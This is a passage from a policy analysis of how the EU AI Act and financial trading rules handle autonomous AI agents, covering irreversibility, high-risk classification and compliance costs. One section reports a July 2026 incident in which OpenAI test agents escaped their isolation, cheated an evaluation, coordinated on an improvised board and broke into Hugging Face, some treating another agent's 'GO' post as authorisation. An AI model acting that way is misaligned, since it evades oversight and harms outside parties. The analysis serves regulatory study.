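Engineers can often create a safe state, though. Many databases can hold a batch of changes as provisional until someone confirms it, and Railway's 48-hour delay does something similar for deletions. Nothing similar is possible for an email that a customer has already read. For actions like that, a stop button is useful only if the agent pauses before acting.

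Nannini and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from the text of the Act. When agents email third parties, move money, change live databases or deploy code, they argue, reviewing the actions afterwards is not enough if the provider finds in its own risk assessment that their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then add ways to intervene in real time, such as confirmation prompts, undo functions where feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. To keep delays tolerable, they suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval while the agent continues with the rest.

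Of the high-risk duties, this one comes closest to addressing irreversible actions. It would still depend on people noticing a bad request, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. It also has a gap, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The provider must design and explain oversight measures, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversight, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement the provider's measures. The shop might therefore be able to switch off the approval gate without breaking the Act.

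Limits on access would have helped Replit and PocketOS more. Nannini and colleagues derive such limits from the Act's cybersecurity requirement. Like PocketOS's founder, they think instructions to the model are not enough. The software around the model should not offer the forbidden action, so an agent that summarises email would be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. This is sound engineering but quite a broad reading of the law, because the requirement is about resisting outsiders who try to misuse or alter a system, and neither company's agent was under attack.

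Technical standards could settle some of these questions. According to the European Parliament, the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if its provider follows the official European standards, most of which are still unfinished. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to spell out how oversight works for autonomous agents and what accuracy means for open-ended tasks. Until the standards do so, a provider whose agent became high-risk by default would have to work this out alone.

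### Agents that change after sale

High-risk status would amount to a ban for some agents. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it. A later change that the assessment did not foresee counts as a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment.

Nannini and colleagues apply this rule to several ways in which an agent can change. Choosing among documented tools or looking up documents is acceptable as long as the provider tested and recorded this behaviour. An agent whose model keeps learning from customers' data may need a new assessment. The hardest case is behavioural drift, where an agent gradually starts to act differently without anyone deciding to change it. For example, it might accumulate memories across sessions or combine its tools in ways the provider never expected. If the provider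 cannot detect the drift, it cannot tell whether the agent on the market still behaves like the one it assessed, so it cannot demonstrate compliance with the rules on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.

The researchers conclude that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. They presented this in April 2026 as the existing legal position, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply and no court has tested the conclusion. A regulator might also accept weaker evidence of stability than the researchers would.

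The word "untraceable" is important because, the researchers suggest, a provider could comply by saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. A coding agent that starts every job with the same tools and an empty memory could probably meet this standard, but a personal assistant that has been learning its owner's habits for a year might not. The researchers say that no one has yet published the methods needed to evaluate systems of several agents working together.

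Supporters of a default could welcome this result for dangerous agents. If a provider cannot tell whether an agent with access to bank accounts has changed its behaviour, keeping it off the market seems fair. But paragraph 12 could also ban an assistant for learning that its owner prefers aisle seats, if the assistant's advertising were broad enough, and that would be much harder to justify.

### The case for a default

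The best argument for making agents high-risk by default is that providers hold most of the evidence of serious risk that the Commission wants before it adds a use to Annex III. Anthropic can sample a million of its customers' tool calls, whereas a regulator has to rely on news reports. Under a closed list, a provider takes on no extra duties by measuring and publishing nothing. A default would reverse this incentive, because a provider would need evidence to get out of the high-risk class.

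Paragraph 12 does not make providers disclose how often their agents fail, because a provider can rebut the presumption by showing what its agent is for. A different presumption could require disclosure, but so could a simple duty to publish failure rates.

A default also makes it harder to game the categories. Without one, the maker of a CV-ranking agent can call it a productivity tool and bury a disclaimer in the terms of service. Paragraph 12 addresses this fairly well, but not the opposite case, in which the maker of a powerful general agent markets it as a developer tool. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act offers little guidance on classifying adaptable, multipurpose systems, which leaves room for convenient interpretations. Only a default without exceptions would rule out gaming completely, but it would treat the writing assistant and the database agent alike.

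Supporters can also point out that a default protects people before harm occurs, which matters most for irreversible actions. Nannini and colleagues looked for such protection in other EU laws and found a gap. The General Product Safety Regulation, which requires consumer products to be safe, probably does not cover software sold by itself. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover such software but deals with security against intrusion and disruption, so it cannot require that an agent not harm people in normal operation.

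The gap is a good reason to require some kind of check before sale, but a weaker reason to impose the full set of high-risk duties, several of which would have done little to help the shop.

### What compliance costs

The most common objection to a high-risk default is its cost, and the available estimates are poor. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes it to the European Commission, but does not name the source document, so the estimate's date and scope are unclear.

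Mills says that the range applies to high-risk systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems would cost more. Most coding and invoice agents are not already subject to those rules, so for them the range is better understood as a minimum than as an average.

Much of the uncertainty concerns quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an early dispute over whether to count the cost of setting one up, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, included it in his estimate. Commission staff left it out of theirs because most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system, and said including it would be "misleading".

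For agents, either assumption could be right. A large software company probably has suitable procedures already, while a start-up with five employees probably doesn't. A company also needs only one set of procedures for all its products, so the cost per agent depends on how many agents it sells. Mueller also pointed out that the total cost depends on what fraction of AI systems count as high-risk. A default is designed to raise that fraction, so it would also raise the total cost.

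Fixed costs also favour large firms because, as Mills notes, the cost per system is much the same whatever the size of the company. KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, cites a mid-sized industrial firm that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product, and a small legal technology company that faced about a thousand pages of applicable rules. KIBV calls these cases representative, but it speaks for such companies and had an interest in choosing striking examples.

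Legislators can soften this effect while keeping the default. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Omnibus proposal extended simplified quality-management rules from the smallest businesses to all small and medium-sized ones. This reduces what may be the largest fixed cost, though small firms would still have to test, document and monitor each agent.

### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows when a default would be worth its cost. Suppose there are 1,000 agents on the market, 30 of them dangerous, and that high-risk status costs €30,000 per agent and prevents all the harm a dangerous agent would do. The €30,000 is roughly in the middle of Mills's range for compliance costs, and the other numbers are invented.

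A default that covers all 1,000 agents costs €30 million, at €30,000 each, and misses none of the 30 dangerous ones. The alternative is a trigger, a test that picks out agents by what they can do, such as deleting live data or sending money without approval. If the trigger catches 90% of the dangerous agents and wrongly includes 5% of the harmless ones, it covers 27 dangerous agents and about 49 harmless ones, costs about €2.3 million, and misses three dangerous agents.

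The default therefore costs an extra €27.7 million and catches three additional dangerous agents. It is the better choice only if those three would have caused losses of more than about €9.2 million each.

The default looks much better when compared with having no rule. It pays for itself if the average dangerous agent would cause a loss of more than €1 million, but the trigger does so at about €84,000. Someone who compares the default only with having no rule may conclude that it is worthwhile and overlook the trigger, which provides most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

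The €9.2 million figure is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Agents covered by the trigger | Dangerous agents missed | Loss per missed agent above which the default is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | about 76 | 3 | €9.2 million |
| The trigger finds only half of the dangerous agents | about 64 | 15 | €1.9 million |
| 300 of the 1,000 agents are dangerous | 305 | 30 | €0.7 million |
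| High-risk duties prevent only half of the harm | about 76 | 3 | €18.5 million |
| Compliance costs €300,000 per agent | about 76 | 3 | €92 million |

The default works best when dangerous agents are common or hard to recognise. Both are possible, because nobody knows what share of agents can do serious irreversible damage, and a provider may not know what access its customers will grant. Cursor could hardly have predicted that its agent would find a token with full control of PocketOS's hosting account. A trigger based on the permissions a provider declares might therefore identify far fewer than 90% of the dangerous agents.

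However, the duties fit agents badly, so they would surely not prevent all the harm. PocketOS's customers had their bookings disrupted for a weekend, but the data was recovered, so the damage was probably far below €9.2 million. An agent with access to a large company's payment accounts could cause more damage than that in one night.

Paragraph 12 does poorly in this comparison. If half of the 1,000 agents are sold for general use without proper exclusions, and these are no more likely to be dangerous than the others, the presumption would cover 500 agents, including 15 dangerous ones, at a cost of €15 million. That is €1 million for each dangerous agent covered, the same as if officials had picked 500 agents at random. The presumption would do somewhat better if general-purpose agents tend to have more tools and permissions, which is plausible.

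### Supervision and the way out

The same numbers illustrate the worry about diluted supervision. Suppose the authorities have enough staff to inspect 50 agents a year and choose them at random from those the law covers. On average, they would inspect one or two dangerous agents under the default and about 18 under the trigger. A tight limit on inspections is realistic, since Gardhouse and colleagues report that governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

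Most providers would assess themselves, and inspectors would set priorities, perhaps starting with the agents that have the most power. But inspectors who did this would be applying a trigger of their own. The default would then mainly add paperwork for the agents that inspectors never look at, although it would also give inspectors documents to consult when something went wrong.

The calculation also assumes that harmless agents cannot leave the high-risk class. If they can, a default may be much cheaper. Suppose it costs a provider €1,000 to show that an agent cannot delete live data or move money. Removing the 970 harmless agents then costs €970,000 and compliance for the 30 dangerous ones costs €900,000, for a total of less than €1.9 million. That is cheaper than the trigger, and the default still covers every dangerous agent as long as none is wrongly allowed to leave.

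An exit from the high-risk class has to be accurate as well as easy to use. Paragraph 12 offers an easy exit, but a provider can take it by rewriting its documents without changing the agent. A better exit would depend on what the agent can do, so that a dangerous agent could leave the class only by becoming less dangerous. Its provider might remove its ability to delete live data, for example, or make sure that customers can undo every deletion for 48 hours.

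With an exit like this, a default and a trigger would cover nearly the same agents. They would still differ when nobody knows how dangerous an agent is, because a default would keep it in the high-risk class until its provider found out, while a trigger would keep it out until someone else did.

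## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

Developers test agents to find out how dangerous they are before they do damage, but the tests can also harm people. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The break-in harmed outsiders, but the EU's high-risk rules did not apply to the agents, because most ran on a model that was not on the market and none had a use listed in Annex III.

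### From an impossible test to an attack

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it set the scope and could remove non-public information. The investigators say they note any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable" AI agents, so their numbers are approximate.

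In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret piece of text. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

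OpenAI had tried to isolate its test agents from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions through flaws in the company's internal systems. METR found that from 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Most had already obtained the secret text by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

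The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. The agents also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). From 13 July they attacked OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate.

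Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, because it treated the message as authorisation. An approval gate has to be outside the agents' control, or one agent can approve another's attack.

### How well the case fits the argument

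The incident is good evidence that a system's area of use can be a poor guide to the damage it can do. These agents could find and exploit weaknesses in other companies' computers, even though an internal evaluation sounds like a very safe use. They also worked for days without a person approving their steps.

The break-in developed through a chain of actions whose danger was hard to see in any one step, and the early steps were easy to dismiss. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity disrupted an internal system. Its staff repaired the system and restarted the evaluations, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or its significance.

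The case is weaker evidence about irreversibility. Hugging Face can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, but it can't make copied data secret again. According to OpenAI, some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The known permanent losses seem small, though the same access could have allowed much worse damage.

### The exemptions for research and testing

The EU AI Act has two exemptions that OpenAI could try to use. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Both exemptions spare researchers a lot of paperwork for experiments that may never become products, which is reasonable as long as the experiments stay contained.

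Article 2(6) is the harder exemption for OpenAI to use. OpenAI called its main model in the incident an internal research model, but a regulator could answer that a commercial developer's research also serves its products, so science is not the sole purpose. Article 2(8) fits better because the agents were taking part in a test. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers think Article 2(8) puts such testing outside the Act.

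The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Although the agents reached real-world systems, OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face.

A better argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. OpenAI described only the other, more capable model as "pre-release" in its first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, an exemption for testing *before* a model goes on the market is hard to apply to it. OpenAI might reply that it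 had never sold the version it was testing, which had reduced safeguards.

The internal model's status under the Act may depend on whether OpenAI's staff were also using it for ordinary work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally, even if the company never sells it. On that reading, the Act covers a model that staff use every day but not one still in testing.

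The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's "development", sale and use, which suggests that not everything before sale is exempt. But the duty could also be read more narrowly, as beginning when the model goes on sale and then covering risks from its development too. On the wording alone, the Commission seems to have the better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI about the internal model that did most of the damage.

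### The rules for the most powerful models

That duty belongs to the Act's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which do take account of autonomy. These are models powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also add a model to the class using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) covers what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. A model's autonomy can therefore help bring it under stricter rules, whatever sector it is used in.

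Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how to do this. The July incident involved two risks that signatories must assess. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the other is that a model will help with cyberattacks.

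When signatories to the Code identify systemic risks, one characteristic they consider is whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Irreversibility also shortens a reporting deadline. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules would have done little for the online shop or PocketOS. They bind only companies that develop the most powerful models, and they cover only large risks. Losing one firm's bookings for a weekend is not a systemic risk, so Anthropic could meet every duty for its model while a coding agent built on it deleted a customer's database. The company that builds the agent and the customer that runs it decide which tools and permissions it gets, but neither has these duties unless it also provides such a model. The rules also do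 not cover an agent built on a model below the threshold, unless the Commission designates the model.

### The Commission's inquiries

In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) explains that model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026. That was two weeks after OpenAI detected the attack. The Commission may therefore find it easier to penalise failings that continued into August than the break-in itself.

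In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is involved because its model Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked leading developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

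*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission has only sent its requests and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission argues this, it will have to show that the duty to assess risks applies despite the research exemption.

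A formal case would also give outsiders more ways to check the companies' accounts of the break-in. The regulation on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts. METR's investigators could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem.

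### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a wrong that affects the public as a whole. California could bring these claims without deciding whether the agents were on the market. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

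The two sides also differ over how OpenAI discovered the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI itself claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and that it linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later and then notified the company. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, so in both accounts it knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

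Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and an order to change how OpenAI works, which could cost the company far more. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

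### A matter of laboratory security?

Bonta's complaint also expresses well the view that the break-in has little to do with how agents are classified. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, the remedy is better laboratory security and enforcement of existing laws.

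OpenAI had safeguards for its public products but did not use them in the evaluation. In tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

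A law treating every agent as high-risk by default would probably have imposed no extra duties here. The EU's high-risk duties apply when a company sells an agent or puts it into service, and these agents were still in testing. The incident is therefore poor evidence for such a rule.

Computer-crime law is of limited use here. Under the main US and EU hacking laws, unauthorised access is a crime only if it is intentional. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge software. California's claims do not require proof that anyone wanted the agents to attack, but the state brought them four months after the damage.

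Better security would have helped, but someone still has to decide how much a laboratory needs. OpenAI left its safeguards switched off, and Hugging Face and its customers bore part of the risk. The online shop had the same problem when it skipped a check because its customers would bear most of the loss. A legal duty to contain tests would address this without creating a new legal class of agents.

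Such a duty would still need a way to identify the dangerous tests, since most software experiments need no special containment. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This company policy works like an action-based duty, and a legislator could require something similar of every large laboratory. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to everyone else, and OpenAI expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable capabilities soon.

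## Automated trading: duties tied to the power to act

Stock-market regulators already impose duties like this on a whole industry. Trading software can send orders within milliseconds without a person approving each one, and a completed trade is usually final. The United States and the EU therefore attach duties to trading on an exchange, whether or not the software counts as AI.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

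Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order penalising the firm, Knight installed new code on the router in late July 2012, but a technician missed one server. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that program on.

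The old program had counted the shares it traded for a customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the system and did not retest the program. On the morning of 1 August 2012, 212 small customer orders set off the faulty code, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold short (sold without owning them) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

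Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed such emails as alerts. Senior staff then saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the system that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old program on those too.

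Knight settled the case without admitting or denying these findings. Its router followed fixed rules, like the invoice script that the EU AI Act leaves out. But the failure closely fits the argument for more scrutiny, because nobody approved the orders one by one, each order looked ordinary on its own, and Knight could not reverse most of the trades.

### Cancelling a trade by rule

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The exchange's test was whether the price was at least 30% above or below the stock's opening price, according to a report in the Daily Maverick. The thresholds were lower for stocks in which a circuit breaker had automatically halted trading after a sharp price move. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* lists them as 10% for shares priced at $25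 or less, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for those above $50.

These rules make some completed trades legally reversible, even though no technical mechanism undoes them. The rules are narrow because cancelling a trade also affects the party on the other side. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, refused to cancel more of Knight's trades and saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from its mistakes.

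Cancelling a trade or a payment usually causes someone else a loss, unlike Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. A law that let companies reverse their agents' mistaken payments would therefore have to specify who bears the loss. With fixed thresholds, everyone at least knows beforehand which trades might be cancelled.

### The US rule on market access

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (SEC, 2010) explains the need for the rule with a calculation. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If its owner takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

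A broker must therefore have automatic checks that act before an order reaches the exchange. These must be "reasonably designed" to block an order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to duplicate an earlier order. The broker must also keep unauthorised people out of the system and make sure its surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

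Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity with no checks, a practice known as naked access. The SEC ended it by requiring brokers to control the checks themselves, with limited exceptions for customers that are also registered brokers.

Market access triggers all these duties. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines it mainly as the ability to trade on an exchange or similar platform as a member or subscriber. The duties apply whether a person or a program creates the order, and whether the broker trades for itself or for a customer.

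The market access rule is close to a pure action-based duty. The SEC identified a dangerous power and required the party that controls access to it to check each use, without needing a list of sensitive purposes. A broker can escape the rule only by giving up its access, whereas a provider might avoid the European Commission's draft presumption about general-purpose agents by rewriting its marketing.

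### The EU's rules on algorithmic trading

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, covers algorithmic trading, in which a computer sets the details of orders with little or no human involvement. Autonomy is therefore part of what triggers regulation in the EU, unlike in the United States. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the duties in detail and exempts programs from most of the testing rules if they only propose trades for people to carry out.

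The EU's rules did not apply to Knight, but its failure is a useful test of them:

| Stage | What the firm must do | Relevance to Knight's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from live systems, have a designated person approve it, and set limits on its orders, positions and markets | Knight had no second person check the installation |
| Each order | Block abnormal prices, values and volumes, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a person re-enables it | A limit on repeated trades could have stopped the faulty server early |
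| During trading | Have the trader and an independent risk team monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds | Knight's monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts about its exposure |
| Emergency | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | This would have withdrawn waiting orders but not reversed completed trades |
| Every year | Reassess the systems and test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Knight's reviews did not consider a malfunction in the router |

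The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind every order, and it stays fully responsible for software it buys from others.

If a firm still wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, its risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override its limits this way only in exceptional circumstances. This is also an approval gate, but it should rarely be needed and it involves someone other than the trader, so it may work better than the frequent prompts that Anthropic tested.

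### Why the rule did not save Knight

The US rule began to apply in July 2011 and was fully in force by the end of that November, eight months before the failure. Knight's compliance staff had assessed the firm's controls and judged them good enough, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. The staff had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. According to the SEC, this was an unintentional drafting error that he did not notice.

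Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data as the market opened after a weekend exercise. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It still could not test whether a system was relying on stale data, which was also the problem at the online shop.

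An action-based duty can therefore fail even when it covers the right firms and requires the right things. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the failure, and that Knight should have connected its financial limits to the system that sent orders. The duty was weak because it left each firm to work out how its own systems might go wrong. A duty to install a particular control, such as the EU's cut-off after repeated trades, leaves less to the firm's judgment. Making a system high-risk under the EU AI Act would not necessarily solve this problem, since most providers would also assess themselves under that Act.

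Knight also had a financial reason to be careful. Unlike the online shop, it bore most of the loss itself, and its shareholders lost 70% of their equity, according to Financial Planning. The $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight still overlooked a danger that nearly destroyed it, so higher fines would probably have made little difference.

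### How well the rules have worked since

Firms rarely publicise the orders that their controls block, so it is hard to say how many accidents such rules have prevented. A case at Citigroup, where the controls partly worked, gives some idea. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day, and it sold $1.4 billion of them.

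The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* adds that the trader could override a pop-up alert without scrolling down to read all the warnings. The automatic block therefore did more good than the warning, although a limit that lets $189 billion through is hard to justify. The algorithm's slow pace probably also helped, because it sold less than 1% of what it received.

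The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms. All ten had adequate checks before each trade, and many had systems that stopped an order that breached a limit from leaving the firm's own servers. But some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, some had compliance staff who did not understand the controls, and some that bought algorithms from outside did not know how the developers had built them. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to an information request, the FCA said it had required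 two firms to attest to their progress.

The sample was small, and the FCA relied largely on the firms' own documents and on meetings with them. The pattern is still plausible, because the quality of a test is a matter of judgement, while a firm either has a working limit or doesn't. A legislator who wrote similar duties for AI agents should probably expect firms to comply better with the limits than with the self-assessments.

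### Financial regulators on AI agents

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers under the SEC, has so far relied on its existing rules. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists the risks of agents that act without human approval or exceed their intended authority. He also reports that brokers are beginning to explore agents that devise strategies and execute trades. He adds that FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so they already apply to agents.

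The Bank of England has moved further. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was studying whether trading agents might "herd", all selling at once and worsening a market fall. A firm's own limits would be a weak defence, because each firm's orders could be reasonable by themselves. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything they do. She raised the possibility of kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient.

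Breeden also noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

In November 2026, the FCA published its expectations for companies that offer agents in financial services in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments, rather than only giving information. Whether a company needs the FCA's authorisation depends on what its agent does, and calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. Regulated firms must understand how much autonomy their systems have and what real-time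 controls those systems need. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

Regulators elsewhere also emphasize access. Switzerland's FINMA wants financial firms to control which systems autonomous AI can reach (EconoTimes, *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance*, 2026). The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper that does not set policy, treats an agent's access and the controls around it as important alongside its model's capability. *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator is planning guidance based on broad principles that would keep people accountable.

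The FCA's approach comes closest to an action-based duty for agents, but it applies only to financial services. A company whose agent pays the company's own invoices is probably not offering a financial service, so it would not need authorisation, however much money the agent can send.

### Agents without an exchange

The trading rules also cover a single industry that is unusually easy to supervise. Every order specifies a security and a quantity, so software can check it against a limit, and the market price helps show whether it is a mistake. Brokers need a licence and trade through a fairly small number of exchanges, which regulators also supervise. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have policies on suspending a member's access and cancelling its trades, so an exchange can still cut off a broker whose own controls fail.

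General agents act through databases, email accounts, cloud services and websites, which have no common format and often no regulator. There is no market price to show that a deletion is a mistake. Some of the trading duties would still work for these agents, because the company running the agent can carry them out alone.

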